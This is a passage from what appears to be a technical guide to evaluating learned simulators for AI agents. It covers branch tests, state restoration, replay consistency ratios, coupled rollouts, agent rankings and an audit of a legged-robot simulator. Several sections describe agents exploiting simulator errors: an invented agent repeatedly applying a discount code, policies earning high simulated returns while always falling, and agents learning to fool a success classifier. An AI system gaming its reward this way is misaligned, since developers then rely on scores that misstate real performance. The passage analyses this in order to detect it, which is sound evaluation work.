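Accuracy also fell as calls changed more of the state. The models were right 36–72% of the time when a call made one change, but none exceeded 4% when a call made five. Part of this drop probably comes from the strict scoring rule, which counts the whole prediction as wrong if a single timestamp is wrong. But the models also missed side effects, and an agent would not see many of these errors. When a call made three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right response in 50–64% of cases.

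A test that compares only responses would count those predictions as correct. A developer who can read the site's database should check it after each action. If the developer can't read it, the test can open the page that displays the changed record and have the simulator predict that page too.

The second way to split the steps is by how close they are to the log, using a distance like those in the previous section. If the simulator does badly only on steps far from the log, the likely cause is poor coverage. If it also does badly on steps close to the log, there must be another cause, since it did well on such steps in the held-out test. The site may have changed, or the distance may leave out something important. The log may also be misleading, as with the customers who knew from stock emails when to click "Buy".

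### Trying several actions from the same state

A branch test detects simulators that ignore the agent's action. The developer samples several candidate actions from the agent's policy and executes each one from the same restored real state. The simulator predicts the result of each action, and the developer checks whether each prediction fits that action's result better than the results of the other actions.

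Many states provide no comparison because the agent keeps choosing the same action. When Gao and colleagues sampled up to eight times to get a different action in ALFWorld, they found one in only 40–61% of attempts.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* builds a branching dataset without restoring any states. It starts from Go-Browse, a collection of recorded agent runs on WebArena's self-hosted websites. Different runs often reach the same page, so the paper merges pages with identical accessibility trees and collects the actions that different runs took from each one. The resulting dataset has 7,730 decision points from 2,839 runs, and 30,920 actions paired with their results.

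In one test, a simulator receives the instruction, history, current page and one action, and describes the next page. A second language model, the judge, receives this description and two real pages in random order. One page is the true result, and the other followed a different action from the same starting page. The judge must pick the page that fits the description without seeing the starting page or the action. Because there are two pages, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

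| Simulator | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to pass the matching test | 80.8% |
| WebDreamer-7B, which writes short summaries of changes | 74.5% |
| WebWorld-8B, which writes full pages | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without further training | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o without further training | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the same data to write full pages | 47.8% |

The first and last rows use the same base model and data, so the training objective explains the difference in their scores. Ordinary next-page training left the simulator no better than guessing at this test. But a low score doesn't prove that a simulator ignores actions. GPT-4o knows a lot about websites, so its score suggests that the way a model writes its descriptions also matters. WebWorld's descriptions are about 4.5 times as long as those of the matching-trained model, and a judge may have trouble finding the one relevant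 change in them.

The judge that produced these scores also supplied the reward for training the winning model. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge instead, that model's lead over WebWorld shrinks from 10.6 points to 3.3.

A judge can also match a prediction to the right result when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the agent applies a discount code a second time, and the simulator wrongly predicts a cart with a lower total. If the alternative is an order confirmation, the judge will still pick the cart page. A branch test should therefore also score each prediction against its own real result, and include pairs of actions that have the same real result. For example, applying the code again and reloading the page both leave the real cart unchanged, but the simulator predicts different totals for the two actions, which exposes the error.

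Still, the ability to distinguish results seems to help an agent look ahead. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, a GPT-4o agent completed 13.9% of tasks when it chose one action at a time and 21.8% when it ranked five candidates. With descriptions from the matching-trained simulator, it completed 28.5%.

Merging recorded pages is an imperfect substitute for restoring states. Two carts can look identical while the shop's stock differs, so a difference in results may come from the stock rather than the action. The branches also contain only actions that earlier agents took.

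### What restoring a state requires

A restored state must include everything that affects the next result. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) divides an agent's environment into local files, running processes and the data held by remote services. If an agent corrects a customer database and writes a report about it, restoring only the agent's computer removes the report but leaves the corrections in the database. That combination never occurred in the original run.

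Software that runs entirely in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the developer's own machines, is the easiest case. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for coding agents, saves the file system and the matching agent context after every turn, then starts a fresh virtual machine from the saved files. It doesn't save memory, so this method suits tasks where nothing important exists only in a running program. For programs with long sessions, *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) copies the live session instead, because relaunching from saved files is slow and limits how many alternatives an agent can try. *DeltaBox* (Dong, 2026) reports saving files and memory together in about 11 milliseconds and restoring them in about 2 milliseconds.

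Another option is to start again and replay the recorded actions up to the chosen step, as Gao and colleagues do in their text games. This requires an environment that always responds the same way to the same actions. It also takes time, since testing five candidates at step 31 means repeating the first 30 steps five times. Restoring the same state twice and executing the same action each time is a useful check on either method. If the results differ in anything the scoring rule counts, the restoration is incomplete or the environment is random, and that variation shouldn't be counted as simulator error.

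Live websites rarely allow any of this. An outsider can't take a snapshot of a shop's database, and other customers keep changing it. Guo and colleagues partly solve this for services their system can connect to. The system records how to reverse each supported operation, for instance by saving the old values before it edits a database. But nobody can unsend an email, and cancelling an order doesn't necessarily restore a single-use coupon.

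A developer who owns the site can run the branch test on a private copy. On someone else's site, the best substitute is to bring several fresh sessions to the same page by the same route and assign the candidate actions to them at random. Hidden differences between sessions then average out over many trials. The developer should limit the test to harmless actions, such as changing a quantity, and stay within the site's rules.

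### The cup that stayed on the table

In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that a learned simulator can predict success for actions that fail. A robot policy tried to pick up a cup and empty it into a bin. The researchers ran its actions in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator that served as the real environment, and gave the same starting scene and actions to a learned video simulator. The robot failed to lift the cup in RoboTwin, but in the generated video it lifted the cup and poured out the contents. Chen and colleagues think the video simulator is biased toward the successful behavior in its expert training data. They looked for such errors after two rounds of training with simulated rollouts lowered a policy's success rate on another task from 59% to 14%.

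Their benchmark, WorldEcho, repeats this comparison for 1,750 action sequences across 50 tasks. The sequences come from five sources:

- expert demonstrations in their original scenes;
- expert actions replayed from a different starting scene;
- expert actions with small changes;
- actions chosen by trained policies;
- feasible actions sampled from the robot's whole range.

Four automatic checks test each generated video for blurred images, jerky motion, disappearing grippers and broken arms. Another model estimates the grippers' positions and rotations in the generated and reference videos, and the trajectory error measures how far apart the two paths are after allowing for differences in timing. A video that fails any check gets a fixed penalty of 0.3 instead of its trajectory error. The gated error is the average of these scores, which Chen and colleagues express in meters even though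 it includes rotation.

Six simulators trained on expert demonstrations were all less accurate outside those demonstrations. Their gated error rose by 0.022 to 0.048, and the share of their videos that failed a check rose by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points. For comparison, one of the better simulators had an average gated error of 0.038 over all five sources. Training on a broader mixture of actions lowered the error for all six.

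The penalty strongly affects these scores. Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the lowest trajectory error of the six, 0.019, but 12.9% of its videos failed a check. Those failures contribute about 0.129 × 0.3 ≈ 0.039 to its gated error of 0.055, which puts it behind two simulators that follow the actions less closely. Reporting trajectory error and failure rate separately is more informative.

The trajectory error agrees well with human judgment. In 40 clips, its rank correlation with people's ratings of how well the motion followed the actions was −0.83, where −1 would be perfect agreement. But it measures only the grippers, so a video could score well if the arm moves correctly but a cup wrongly rises with it. A developer who cares about the cup needs to measure its position too.

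### Who chose the actions in published benchmarks

A simulator's high score on a public benchmark is only indirect evidence that it will be accurate on a new agent's actions, and the strength of that evidence depends on whose actions the benchmark contains.

| Benchmark | Who chose the actions | How the sample differs from an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* | Agents in the Go-Browse recordings | Only pages from which different runs took different actions |
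| WorldEcho, from Chen and colleagues | Experts, trained policies and random sampling | Includes altered and transplanted expert actions |
| AgentWorldBench, from *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Five strong language-model agents | Extra weight on first and last turns, and on harder screens |
| *EnvSimBench* | An agent based on GPT-4o-mini | Fixed numbers of easy and hard calls |

AgentWorldBench has 2,170 samples and supplies the true history, so it resembles the test at the start of this section. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the actions for most of the text tasks, and three Qwen models add variety in the tasks with graphical screens. These actions are closer to a modern agent's behavior than human recordings are, but they don't reflect any habits an agent picks up while training in the simulator.

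The benchmark's sampling also gives the first and last turns more weight in the average. For text tasks, it keeps those two turns and three random turns in between. In a 30-turn run, each middle turn has a 3-in-28 chance of being selected, so the first turn counts more than nine times as much as a typical middle turn.

A language-model judge compares each prediction with the real result and rates it for format, factual correctness, consistency, realism and quality. The best simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Three judges ranked the simulators almost identically but gave different absolute scores. The benchmark is therefore good for choosing between simulators, but a score of 58.7 doesn't mean that 58.7% of the predictions were right.

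*EnvSimBench* used a much weaker agent and then selected 400 calls by difficulty, half of which make three to six changes, so its overall average accuracy doesn't reflect the mix of calls any agent normally makes. The accuracy for each type of call is more useful, because a developer can weight it by how often the agent under study makes such calls. The weighted average can only suggest where to test, because it assumes that the agent's calls are about as hard as the benchmark's calls of the same type.

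### How many steps to test

If a simulator gets 85% of 400 independent steps right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points either way. But steps from the same episode are rarely independent. An agent that keeps trying the discount code may produce ten errors in one visit, all from the same fault, and none in the next.

Let *m* be the number of tested steps per episode, and ρ the correlation between the correctness of two steps in the same episode. The equivalent number of independent steps is roughly

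*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, the same 400 steps give very different precision depending on how many episodes they come from:

| Episodes | Tested steps per episode | Equivalent independent steps | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | ±3.5 points |
| 80 | 5 | 222 | ±4.7 points |
| 20 | 20 | 83 | ±7.7 points |

With 20 steps per episode, getting back to 3.5 points would take 96 episodes, or 1,920 steps. If scoring takes the most work, for example because a person has to check each prediction, scoring a few random steps from many episodes is better than scoring every step from a few episodes.

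Nobody knows ρ in advance, but resampling whole episodes gives a confidence interval without it. An evaluator with 96 recorded episodes draws 96 of them at random with replacement, keeps all the tested steps from each, and calculates the accuracy. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. The interval tends to be too narrow when there are only a few episodes.

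*EvoBelief* (2026) resamples individual steps instead, using 1,500 steps per benchmark. If many of those steps share an episode, its intervals are also too narrow. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) handles a similar problem better by resampling tasks when it measures task success, keeping all 64 attempts at each task together. A step-level test should do the same if the agent attempts each task several times. A branch test should keep together all the candidate actions from one state and all the states from one episode.

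Splitting the results requires more data. If purchases make up 5% of the agent's actions, 400 steps contain only about 20 of them. Even if those 20 were independent, the margin of error at 85% accuracy would be about 16 points. The smallest groups in *EnvSimBench* have only four to six samples, so one prediction can move a result by 17 to 25 points. Rare but important actions therefore need their own tests. The developer can test 200 purchases, as long as they count for only 5% in the overall accuracy.

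## Checking whole episodes against the real environment

Single-step tests start every prediction from the true history, so they don't show whether a mistake on one page would change how an episode ends. To find out, a developer has to leave the simulator's errors uncorrected and measure what the agent achieves in the real environment.

### Replaying simulated episodes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, a study first released in December 2025, did this with text environments. Their replay test has three steps:

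1. The agent attempts a set of tasks in the real environment. The share it completes is its real success rate.
2. The agent attempts tasks in the simulator, which writes every response and decides when a task is complete.
3. A script executes the actions from step 2, in the same order, in the real environment. The share of tasks they complete is the replayed success rate.

The consistency ratio is the replayed success rate divided by the real success rate. A ratio of 1 means the agent completes as many real tasks when it chooses actions based on simulated responses as when it chooses them based on real ones.

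The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate four environments: ALFWorld, SciWorld (simple science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (an imitation shopping site). GPT-4o played all the training episodes, 70,000 for WebShop and 40,000 for each of the others, and the researchers kept both failed and successful ones. They then ran the replay test on seven agents, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the agents' average results with the Qwen-based simulators. Next-state accuracy is the share of held-out steps where the simulator got both the text and the completion signal exactly right.

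| Environment | Next-state accuracy | Real success | Simulated success | Replayed success | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The simulator is more accurate in WebShop than in TextWorld, but its ratio is much lower in WebShop. Many TextWorld errors are only differences in wording. In one game, the real response to examining a door begins "it is what it is", while the simulated response describes the door as well-built. The instructions for that game also list almost every action, so an agent can win without learning much from the responses.

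In WebShop, the agent picks a product from search results, and the simulator has to predict what the search engine would return. If the simulator invents a product, the agent can't click on that product in the real shop. When Li and colleagues started the simulated episodes from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Since a search rarely changes anything in a shop, developers can often use real search results and simulate only the pages that follow.

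The simulators scored high in ALFWorld and SciWorld partly because they received a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards, which the agent couldn't see. A developer who can't read the environment's hidden state probably won't get a ratio of 0.96, since Gao and colleagues' ALFWorld simulator was usually wrong about newly revealed objects.

Measures of text similarity would have hidden the WebShop problem. The simulator scored 98.1% on BERTScore, which rates how close two texts are in meaning, but only 79.1% of its predictions were exactly right. In roughly 10% of cases, according to Li and colleagues, the simulator cut off the list of available actions after its opening bracket, which left the agent nothing to click.

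### How far to trust a consistency ratio

Across both simulators and all four environments, only 14 of the 24 ratios for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude are 0.90 or higher, and GPT-5 gets about 0.6 in WebShop with either simulator. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that stronger agents such as these reliably exceed 0.9, and they attribute this to the agents' behaving more like GPT-4o, whose episodes trained the simulators. But GPT-4o gets only 0.56 in WebShop with the Qwen-based simulator, so unfamiliar behavior can't be the main cause of the low WebShop ratios.

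Some of the ratios are also based on very few successes. GPT-4o-mini's ratio of 0.16 in WebShop comes from a replayed success rate of 0.97%, which would be one success in 103 games. Three more successes would have raised the ratio to about 0.65. The same agent's ratio of 1.27 in ALFWorld with the Llama-based simulator comes from about 19 replayed successes and 15 real ones.

A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio is

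ratio × exp(±1.96 × √[(1 − *p*₁)/*x*₁ + (1 − *p*₂)/*x*₂]),

where *p*₁ and *x*₁ are the rate and number of replayed successes, and *p*₂ and *x*₂ are the same for real successes. The test set for each environment has 200 games, but several of the WebShop percentages are exact multiples of 1/109, which suggests that those runs covered only 109. On that assumption, GPT-4o had 18 replayed successes and 32 real ones, and the interval around its ratio of 0.56 runs from 0.34 to 0.94.

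The formula treats the two sets of runs as independent. Using the same tasks in both usually narrows the interval, and a developer can account for this by resampling whole tasks. Under the independence assumption, measuring a ratio of 0.9 to within about 0.1 takes around 700 tasks in each condition if the agent completes half of them in the real environment, or around 110 if it completes 90%.

The ratio also ignores what the simulator reported about each episode. In an invented example, an agent plays 100 simulated episodes, and a script replays them all:

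| | Replay succeeds | Replay fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator reports success | 40 | 10 |
| Simulator reports failure | 10 | 40 |

If the agent's real success rate is also 50%, the consistency ratio is a perfect 1.00, but the simulator still produced the wrong outcome for 20 of the 100 episodes. Reinforcement learning would reward the agent for ten failures and withhold the reward for ten successes.

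The study's results include both errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SciWorld, 45.6% of episodes succeeded in the Qwen-based simulator but 58.0% succeeded on replay, so at least 12% were false failures. The ratio was still fairly high, at 0.88. For GPT-4o-mini in TextWorld, every episode succeeded in the simulator but only 69.4% succeeded on replay. Developers should therefore report all four counts from a table like the one above, especially if the simulator also supplies the reward.

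In other ways, a replay is stricter than the intended use. The script executes a fixed list of actions, so one invented product can make an episode fail even when the agent would have recovered if it had seen the real page. An agent trained in the simulator will see real pages once it is deployed. In SciWorld, agents that learned from 1,000 simulated successes did about as well as agents that learned from 1,000 real ones.

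Even the WebShop simulator was useful for looking ahead. Li and colleagues let agents simulate a checkout before committing to it, and GPT-4o's real success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9% with up to ten checks per episode. But in the first version of the study, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 gained 2.3 points with up to ten checks and only 0.5 with up to 50. They argued that repeated checks change the history the agent reads, and therefore its actions, which makes the simulated outcomes less reliable.

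### Simulators trained on several agents

Training a simulator on episodes from several agents instead of one should make it more reliable for new agents. Li and colleagues tested this in SciWorld with two simulators, one trained on 4,000 GPT-4o episodes and the other on 1,000 episodes each from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They then ran the replay test with four other agents.

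| Agent absent from both training sets | Real success | Ratio, GPT-4o episodes only | Ratio, mixed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.4% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The average of these ratios rises from 0.83 to 0.91, and Li and colleagues conclude that diverse behavior is crucial. The evidence is weaker than this rise suggests. GPT-4o-mini gained about 8 successes in 200 games, which raises the average ratio a lot because that agent's real success rate is so low. The average replayed success rate of the four agents barely changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. Claude's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75, although the mixed data included its episodes.

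The success rates in the simulators changed much more. In the simulator trained only on GPT-4o episodes, the four new agents had an average success rate of 25.9%, 7.4 points below their replayed success. In the one trained on mixed episodes, the average was 43.5%, 9.8 points above their replayed success. An agent trained in the second simulator would see more false successes, and the consistency ratio does not show this.

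Mixed data is still a sensible default, but in this experiment it mainly helped the weakest agent. A developer who expects a new agent to resemble the logging policy may gain little from adding data from other policies, and should repeat the replay test with the new agent whether or not they add that data.

### Acting in reality while seeing only predictions

In a replay test, the real environment comes in only after the simulated episode is over. Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark that the AI company launched in June 2026, runs the two side by side. An agent first plays normally, and its average total reward is *R*₁. It then plays again in what Reka calls a coupled rollout:

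1. The simulator receives the opening observations from the real environment.
2. The agent sees the simulator's predicted image and chooses an action.
3. The real environment and the simulator both execute that action. The real environment supplies the reward, but the agent doesn't see the real image.
4. The simulator predicts the next image, and the process repeats from step 2.

If the average real reward in these episodes is *R*₂, the score is

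return retention = *R*₂ / *R*₁.

If the environment is deterministic and the simulator gets no further real observations, a coupled rollout and a replay produce the same real episode. Retention is then the same as the consistency ratio, except that it uses total reward instead of success. Li and colleagues' replay test had already run one action sequence through both a simulator and a live environment and scored the consequences for text, though Reka says it knows of no earlier benchmark that does this.

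A developer can inspect a simulated episode and remove anything dangerous before replaying it in the real environment. In a coupled rollout, actions take effect in the real environment during the episode, so an agent looking at a simulated shopping cart may already be buying the wrong item. Coupled rollouts therefore suit games and physics engines better than live websites. The benchmark's 125 tasks include 49 Atari games and 50 robot-arm tasks.

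Coupled rollouts need only one prediction per real step, while a planner may try around 10,000 candidate rollouts at each step. Coupled rollouts also show where a simulator fails, because the benchmark records the gap between predicted and real rewards and the step where the two episodes diverge.

Random events complicate the comparison. Suppose an enemy in a game turns left or right with equal probability. A perfect simulator would still predict the wrong turn half the time, and the agent would then dodge an enemy that isn't there. The benchmark therefore re-anchors the simulator at fixed intervals by giving it the real observations so far, which it uses to update its internal state. The agent still sees only predictions, but after each update they start from what really happened.

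With re-anchoring at every step, the simulator never has to predict more than one step ahead, so the test can't detect long-term drift. If an agent will train on simulated rollouts of 50 steps, the interval between anchors should be at least 50 steps. Randomness between anchors can lower the retention of even a perfect simulator. A developer can measure this effect by replacing the simulator with a second copy of the real environment that uses different random numbers.

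A plain ratio also fails when rewards are negative. If every step costs a point and the agent takes 80 steps normally but 160 in the coupled rollout, *R*₂/*R*₁ is 2, which looks like an improvement. Reka fixes a score range for each task to normalize rewards. With a range from −500 to 0, the two results become 0.84 and 0.68, and retention is 0.81.

Reka has since changed the benchmark. API Evangelist's *World Model Gym* (2026), a summary dated July 2, describes a version in which simulators rank action sequences and are scored on normalized regret, which is based on the reward lost by following the simulator's top-ranked sequence instead of the best one. Reka now calls this "decision-based fidelity". This version is closer to a test of looking ahead than the coupled rollout, which tests whether an agent can rely on the simulator for a whole episode.

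### Why the benchmark fixes the agent in advance

Return retention depends on the agent as well as the simulator. An agent that acts at random earns the same reward whatever it sees, so its retention is about 1 even if the simulator outputs noise. Reka therefore provides a competent, frozen agent for each task, and everyone who submits a simulator has to use it.

Freezing the agent also prevents it from adapting to the simulator. An agent trained inside a simulator may learn to avoid the situations that the simulator gets wrong. Its rewards then stay high, and the simulator looks more accurate than it is. This is a good reason to freeze the agent when comparing simulators. But a developer who only wants a working agent may not mind if it avoids those situations, as long as it does well in the real environment.

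Testing with a frozen agent can miss the simulator's errors, because a frozen agent does not search for them as a learning agent does. On the cart page, a frozen agent that always checks out would keep nearly all of its reward, while an agent trained in the same simulator would find the false second discount. A simulator can therefore have a retention score close to 1 even if any agent trained in it would do badly in the real environment.

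Low retention can also be misleading. A frozen agent that learned from sharp images may misread a blurred prediction even when every object is in the right place. An agent trained on the simulator's images could learn to act well despite the blur. Before concluding that the simulator's dynamics are wrong, a developer can blur the real images to a similar degree and check whether the agent's performance drops by as much.

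An audit of simulators for the ANYmal D robot ran a known policy inside the simulators and checked whether the policy behaved normally. This takes fewer resources but has the same limitation. For a simulator meant for training, the more relevant test is a coupled rollout or replay with the agent that trained in it, repeated at several points during training.

### Comparing agents in both environments

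A developer who wants to use a simulator to choose between agents can test directly whether it suits that purpose. The developer freezes several agents of clearly different ability and runs each one from the same starting states in the simulator and the real environment. The developer then checks whether the agents rank in the same order in both, and how much each agent's two scores differ.

*PrimeSim* used this design to compare two video simulators. The eight agents were versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy trained on demonstrations. Each agent attempted ten tasks from 30 starting states per task, once in each video simulator and once in LIBERO, the physics engine that served as the real environment. The agents' success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%.

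The simulator that ranked all eight agents correctly, also called PrimeSim, was off by no more than 7.0 percentage points for any agent. The other simulator, a public video model fine-tuned on the same family of tasks, was off by 8.3 points on average, and its errors grew as the agents improved. The three strongest agents actually succeeded 79.0%, 82.0% and 85.0% of the time, but it estimated 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, ranking the best of the three last. Its rank correlation was still high because it separated the weak agents from the strong ones.

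Even PrimeSim's perfect order is weak evidence when agents are this close. With 300 independent attempts each, the difference between two success rates near 80% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, more than the 3 points separating neighboring agents at the top. Using the same starting states should reduce this noise, but a different set of states could still reverse the order in the physics engine.

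An episode's score also depends on how the test decides that a task is complete. LIBERO uses the positions of the objects, which a video doesn't contain. In the video simulators, an image classifier examined every frame, and the episode counted as a success if the classifier accepted any one of them. If such a classifier wrongly accepted one frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would pass about 18% of failed 200-frame episodes. Errors on neighboring frames usually occur together, so the true share would be lower, but an agent in training could learn to produce images that fool the classifier.

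*WorldGym* has a similar weakness, since a vision-language model supplies its rewards. Running that model on videos from the real environment, where the true outcome is known, separates its errors from the simulator's.

In Li and colleagues' results, a simulator's consistency ratio doesn't always indicate how well it ranks agents. With the Qwen-based simulators, the rank correlation between the seven agents' simulated and real success rates is 0.93 in WebShop, although the average ratio is only 0.67. In SciWorld the average ratio is 0.91, but the rank correlation is 0.68, mainly because the simulator overrates GPT-4-turbo and underrates Claude and Gemini. The Llama-based simulators have rank correlations of 0.79 in WebShop and 0.96 in SciWorld. Seven agents are too few to establish in which environment ranking is easier, but a developer can't substitute one measure for the other.

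### A correct ranking with the wrong scores

Suppose agents A, B and C must each buy a given item within a budget. A shop simulator never shows that an item is out of stock, so for each agent, 40% of the episodes that fail in the real shop succeed in the simulator.

| Agent | Real success | Simulated success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64% | +24 points |
| B | 55% | 40 + 0.6 × 55 = 73% | +18 points |
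| C | 70% | 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 82% | +12 points |

The simulator ranks the three agents correctly, so anyone choosing between them would correctly pick C. But if the shop requires a success rate of 75% before deployment, it would wrongly approve C based on the simulated score. The simulator also understates the benefit of replacing A with C, showing a gain of 18 points when the real gain is 30.

With results from both environments, the developer can correct the scores. All three agents fit the line

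real success = (simulated success − 40) / 0.6,

with both rates in percent. This works as long as the simulator treats a new agent's failures in the same way.

Now suppose agent D trains inside the simulator and learns to apply the discount code repeatedly until the price fits the budget. It succeeds 94% of the time in the simulator, and the corrected estimate of its real success rate is 90%. In the real shop the extra discounts don't work, and D stays within the budget only 35% of the time. D ranks first in the simulator but last in the real shop, and this reversed ranking is what defines exploitation.

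The correction fails because A, B and C never used the second discount, and their results reflect only the errors that affect them. Adding more agents like them will make the fit look better but still won't cover D's behavior. *PrimeSim* has a similar limitation. All eight agents it compared had learned from demonstrations, and training inside the simulator can produce behavior that none of them shows.

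*PrimeSim* did test one agent trained this way. The agent did 200 steps of reinforcement learning entirely inside the video simulator, with the classifier's outputs as rewards. Its success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while the simulator's estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. After training, the estimate was only 1.3 points below the LIBERO result, so the simulator was accurate enough for this amount of optimization. But the run was deliberately short, and longer training would have given the agent more chances to find errors in the simulator or the classifier. Ariq and Ahmad's simulators also ranked existing agents well, yet further training inside them lowered the agents' real scores.

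A ranking test for a training simulator should therefore include agents that trained inside it, ideally saved at several stages of training. If simulated success keeps rising across these stages while real success stalls or falls, the developer should stop training and replay the latest episodes to find the first step where the simulator and the real environment differ.

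## An audit in which prediction accuracy did not predict usable agents

Finding out which checks predict a usable agent requires training agents in many simulators and comparing the results with earlier checks. In November 2026, independent researcher Joyjeet Singh did this for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. Singh trained policies in 33 simulators and tested whether they could walk. Only eight simulators produced walking policies, and a simulator's accuracy over the next few steps was often a poor guide to whether it would produce one.

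### The robot, the recording and the physics model

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) introduced the simulator that Singh audited. It is a neural network that takes the robot's last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, a fiftieth of a second later. Each state has 45 numbers, including the body's speed and tilt and the angle, speed and torque of each of the 12 joints. Policies train on simulated rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds. Some of these policies walked on the real robot, so the method can work. However, the original training also kept updating the simulator with the policy's own data, while Singh's policies trained in fixed simulators.

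A follow-up version of the simulator has five output heads that each predict the next state. When their predictions differ, the training program subtracts a penalty from the policy's reward.

The developers released their code, one trained five-head simulator and one recording of ten 20-second episodes in which a simulated ANYmal D trots on flat ground and never falls. Singh rebuilt the simulator and, before training it on the recording, confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code, so coding errors in the rebuild are unlikely to explain the results that followed. The data are a more likely explanation, because the recording has only 10,000 steps, about 0.17% of the 6 million that Li, Krause and Hutter report using. Only their team knows exactly what data the released simulator was trained on.

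Because Singh had no robot and worked mostly on a 2017 laptop, the policies' final test was in a separate model of ANYmal D, built by hand in the physics engine MuJoCo. The developers' finished policy, called the reference policy here, fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that model. The model does not exactly match the environment where the data was recorded. When Singh replayed recorded joint commands in it, the average error over 100 steps was 1.04, worse than the 0.69 from assuming that the robot never moves. The reference policy could still walk in it because a policy receives each new state and corrects its next command, which a fixed list of commands can't do.

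### High scores in the simulator, falls in every episode

In a pilot, Singh trained policies in the released simulator and in three rebuilt ones, then tested them in the physics model. The policy from the released simulator fell in 10% of episodes, while those from the rebuilt simulators fell in every episode. Yet the policies that always fell had earned higher returns in simulation (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) than the one from the released simulator (2.07). Some of the difference in returns may come from the disagreement penalty, since each rebuilt simulator had only one head and so no disagreement to penalize. Even so, high simulated returns for policies that always fall are a clear case of model exploitation.

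The rebuilt simulators had been accurate on held-out recordings. Singh looked for the reasons they failed and found several:

- None of the 10,000 recorded steps shows a fall, so the simulators had no example to learn from. They ended at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes in a fall. Even with the true history before a real fall, they predicted it within 0.2 seconds in no more than 12% of cases.
- The failed policies produced states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the reference policy did. For the policy from the released simulator, the ratio was 1.9.
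- Only 12.8% of the walking speeds and turning rates that the policies practiced were close to any in the recording.

The missing falls can't be the whole explanation, because the released simulator also missed all eight real falls of its own policy, yet that policy usually stayed upright. Singh then trained a five-head simulator on the same recording, with the penalty switched on. This simulator predicted a fall by about step 17 in every simulated episode. One of its policies stood still, and the other fell in every episode.

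Training can also work on a recording without failures. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) report reasonable results in *Offline Robotic World Model* from about an hour of real walking without falls, using the penalty to keep the policy near the data. They still needed extra data from a physics simulator to make training fully stable.

### A test that rewarded standing still

Singh next compared the released simulator with eight compressed copies of it, training two policies in each. Some copies stored their weights less precisely, and others had weights or whole units removed. Singh registered the test, committing to its questions and decision rules before taking the measurements, and chose total reward in the physics model as the outcome.

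This turned out to be a bad choice. Policies from the two most damaged simulators stood still and ignored every command. Because they never fell, they ranked third and fourth of nine by reward, ahead of a simulator whose policies could walk. Singh therefore introduced a walking score, which gives each step

exp(−[‖*v* − *c*‖² + (ω − *c*_ω)²] / 0.25),

where *v* and ω are the robot's horizontal velocity and turning rate, and *c* and *c*_ω are the commanded ones. Every step after a fall scores zero. Averaged over 96 episodes, the reference policy scores 0.942 and standing still scores 0.069.

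By this score, only the released simulator and its two most lightly compressed copies produced walking policies. These three simulators also had the lowest prediction errors, so accuracy did help identify badly damaged simulators. It helped much less with simulators that predicted well.

### A more accurate simulator in which the robot could not walk

To test whether the small recording was the problem, Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics model, a little over half of them from the reference policy and the rest from weaker policies and noisy or random movement. Singh then trained new five-head simulators from scratch on this data and ran the reference policy inside them. The table compares two of them with the released simulator, which was not trained on any data from this physics model. Errors are averages over all steps up to the given horizon, in units of each variable's standard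 deviation. Tracking is the reward for following commands, as a share of what the reference policy earns in the physics model.

| Simulator | Error, 1 step | Error, 8 steps | Error, 100 steps | Error, 368 steps | Falls of the reference policy | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% | 87% |
| 6 million steps | 0.101 | 0.152 | 0.393 | 5.878 | 23% | 30% |
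| 6 million steps, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% | 47% |

The last simulator was more accurate than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the reference policy, which rarely fell in the physics model, fell in 39% of episodes in the last simulator. Only the error at 368 steps indicated a problem.

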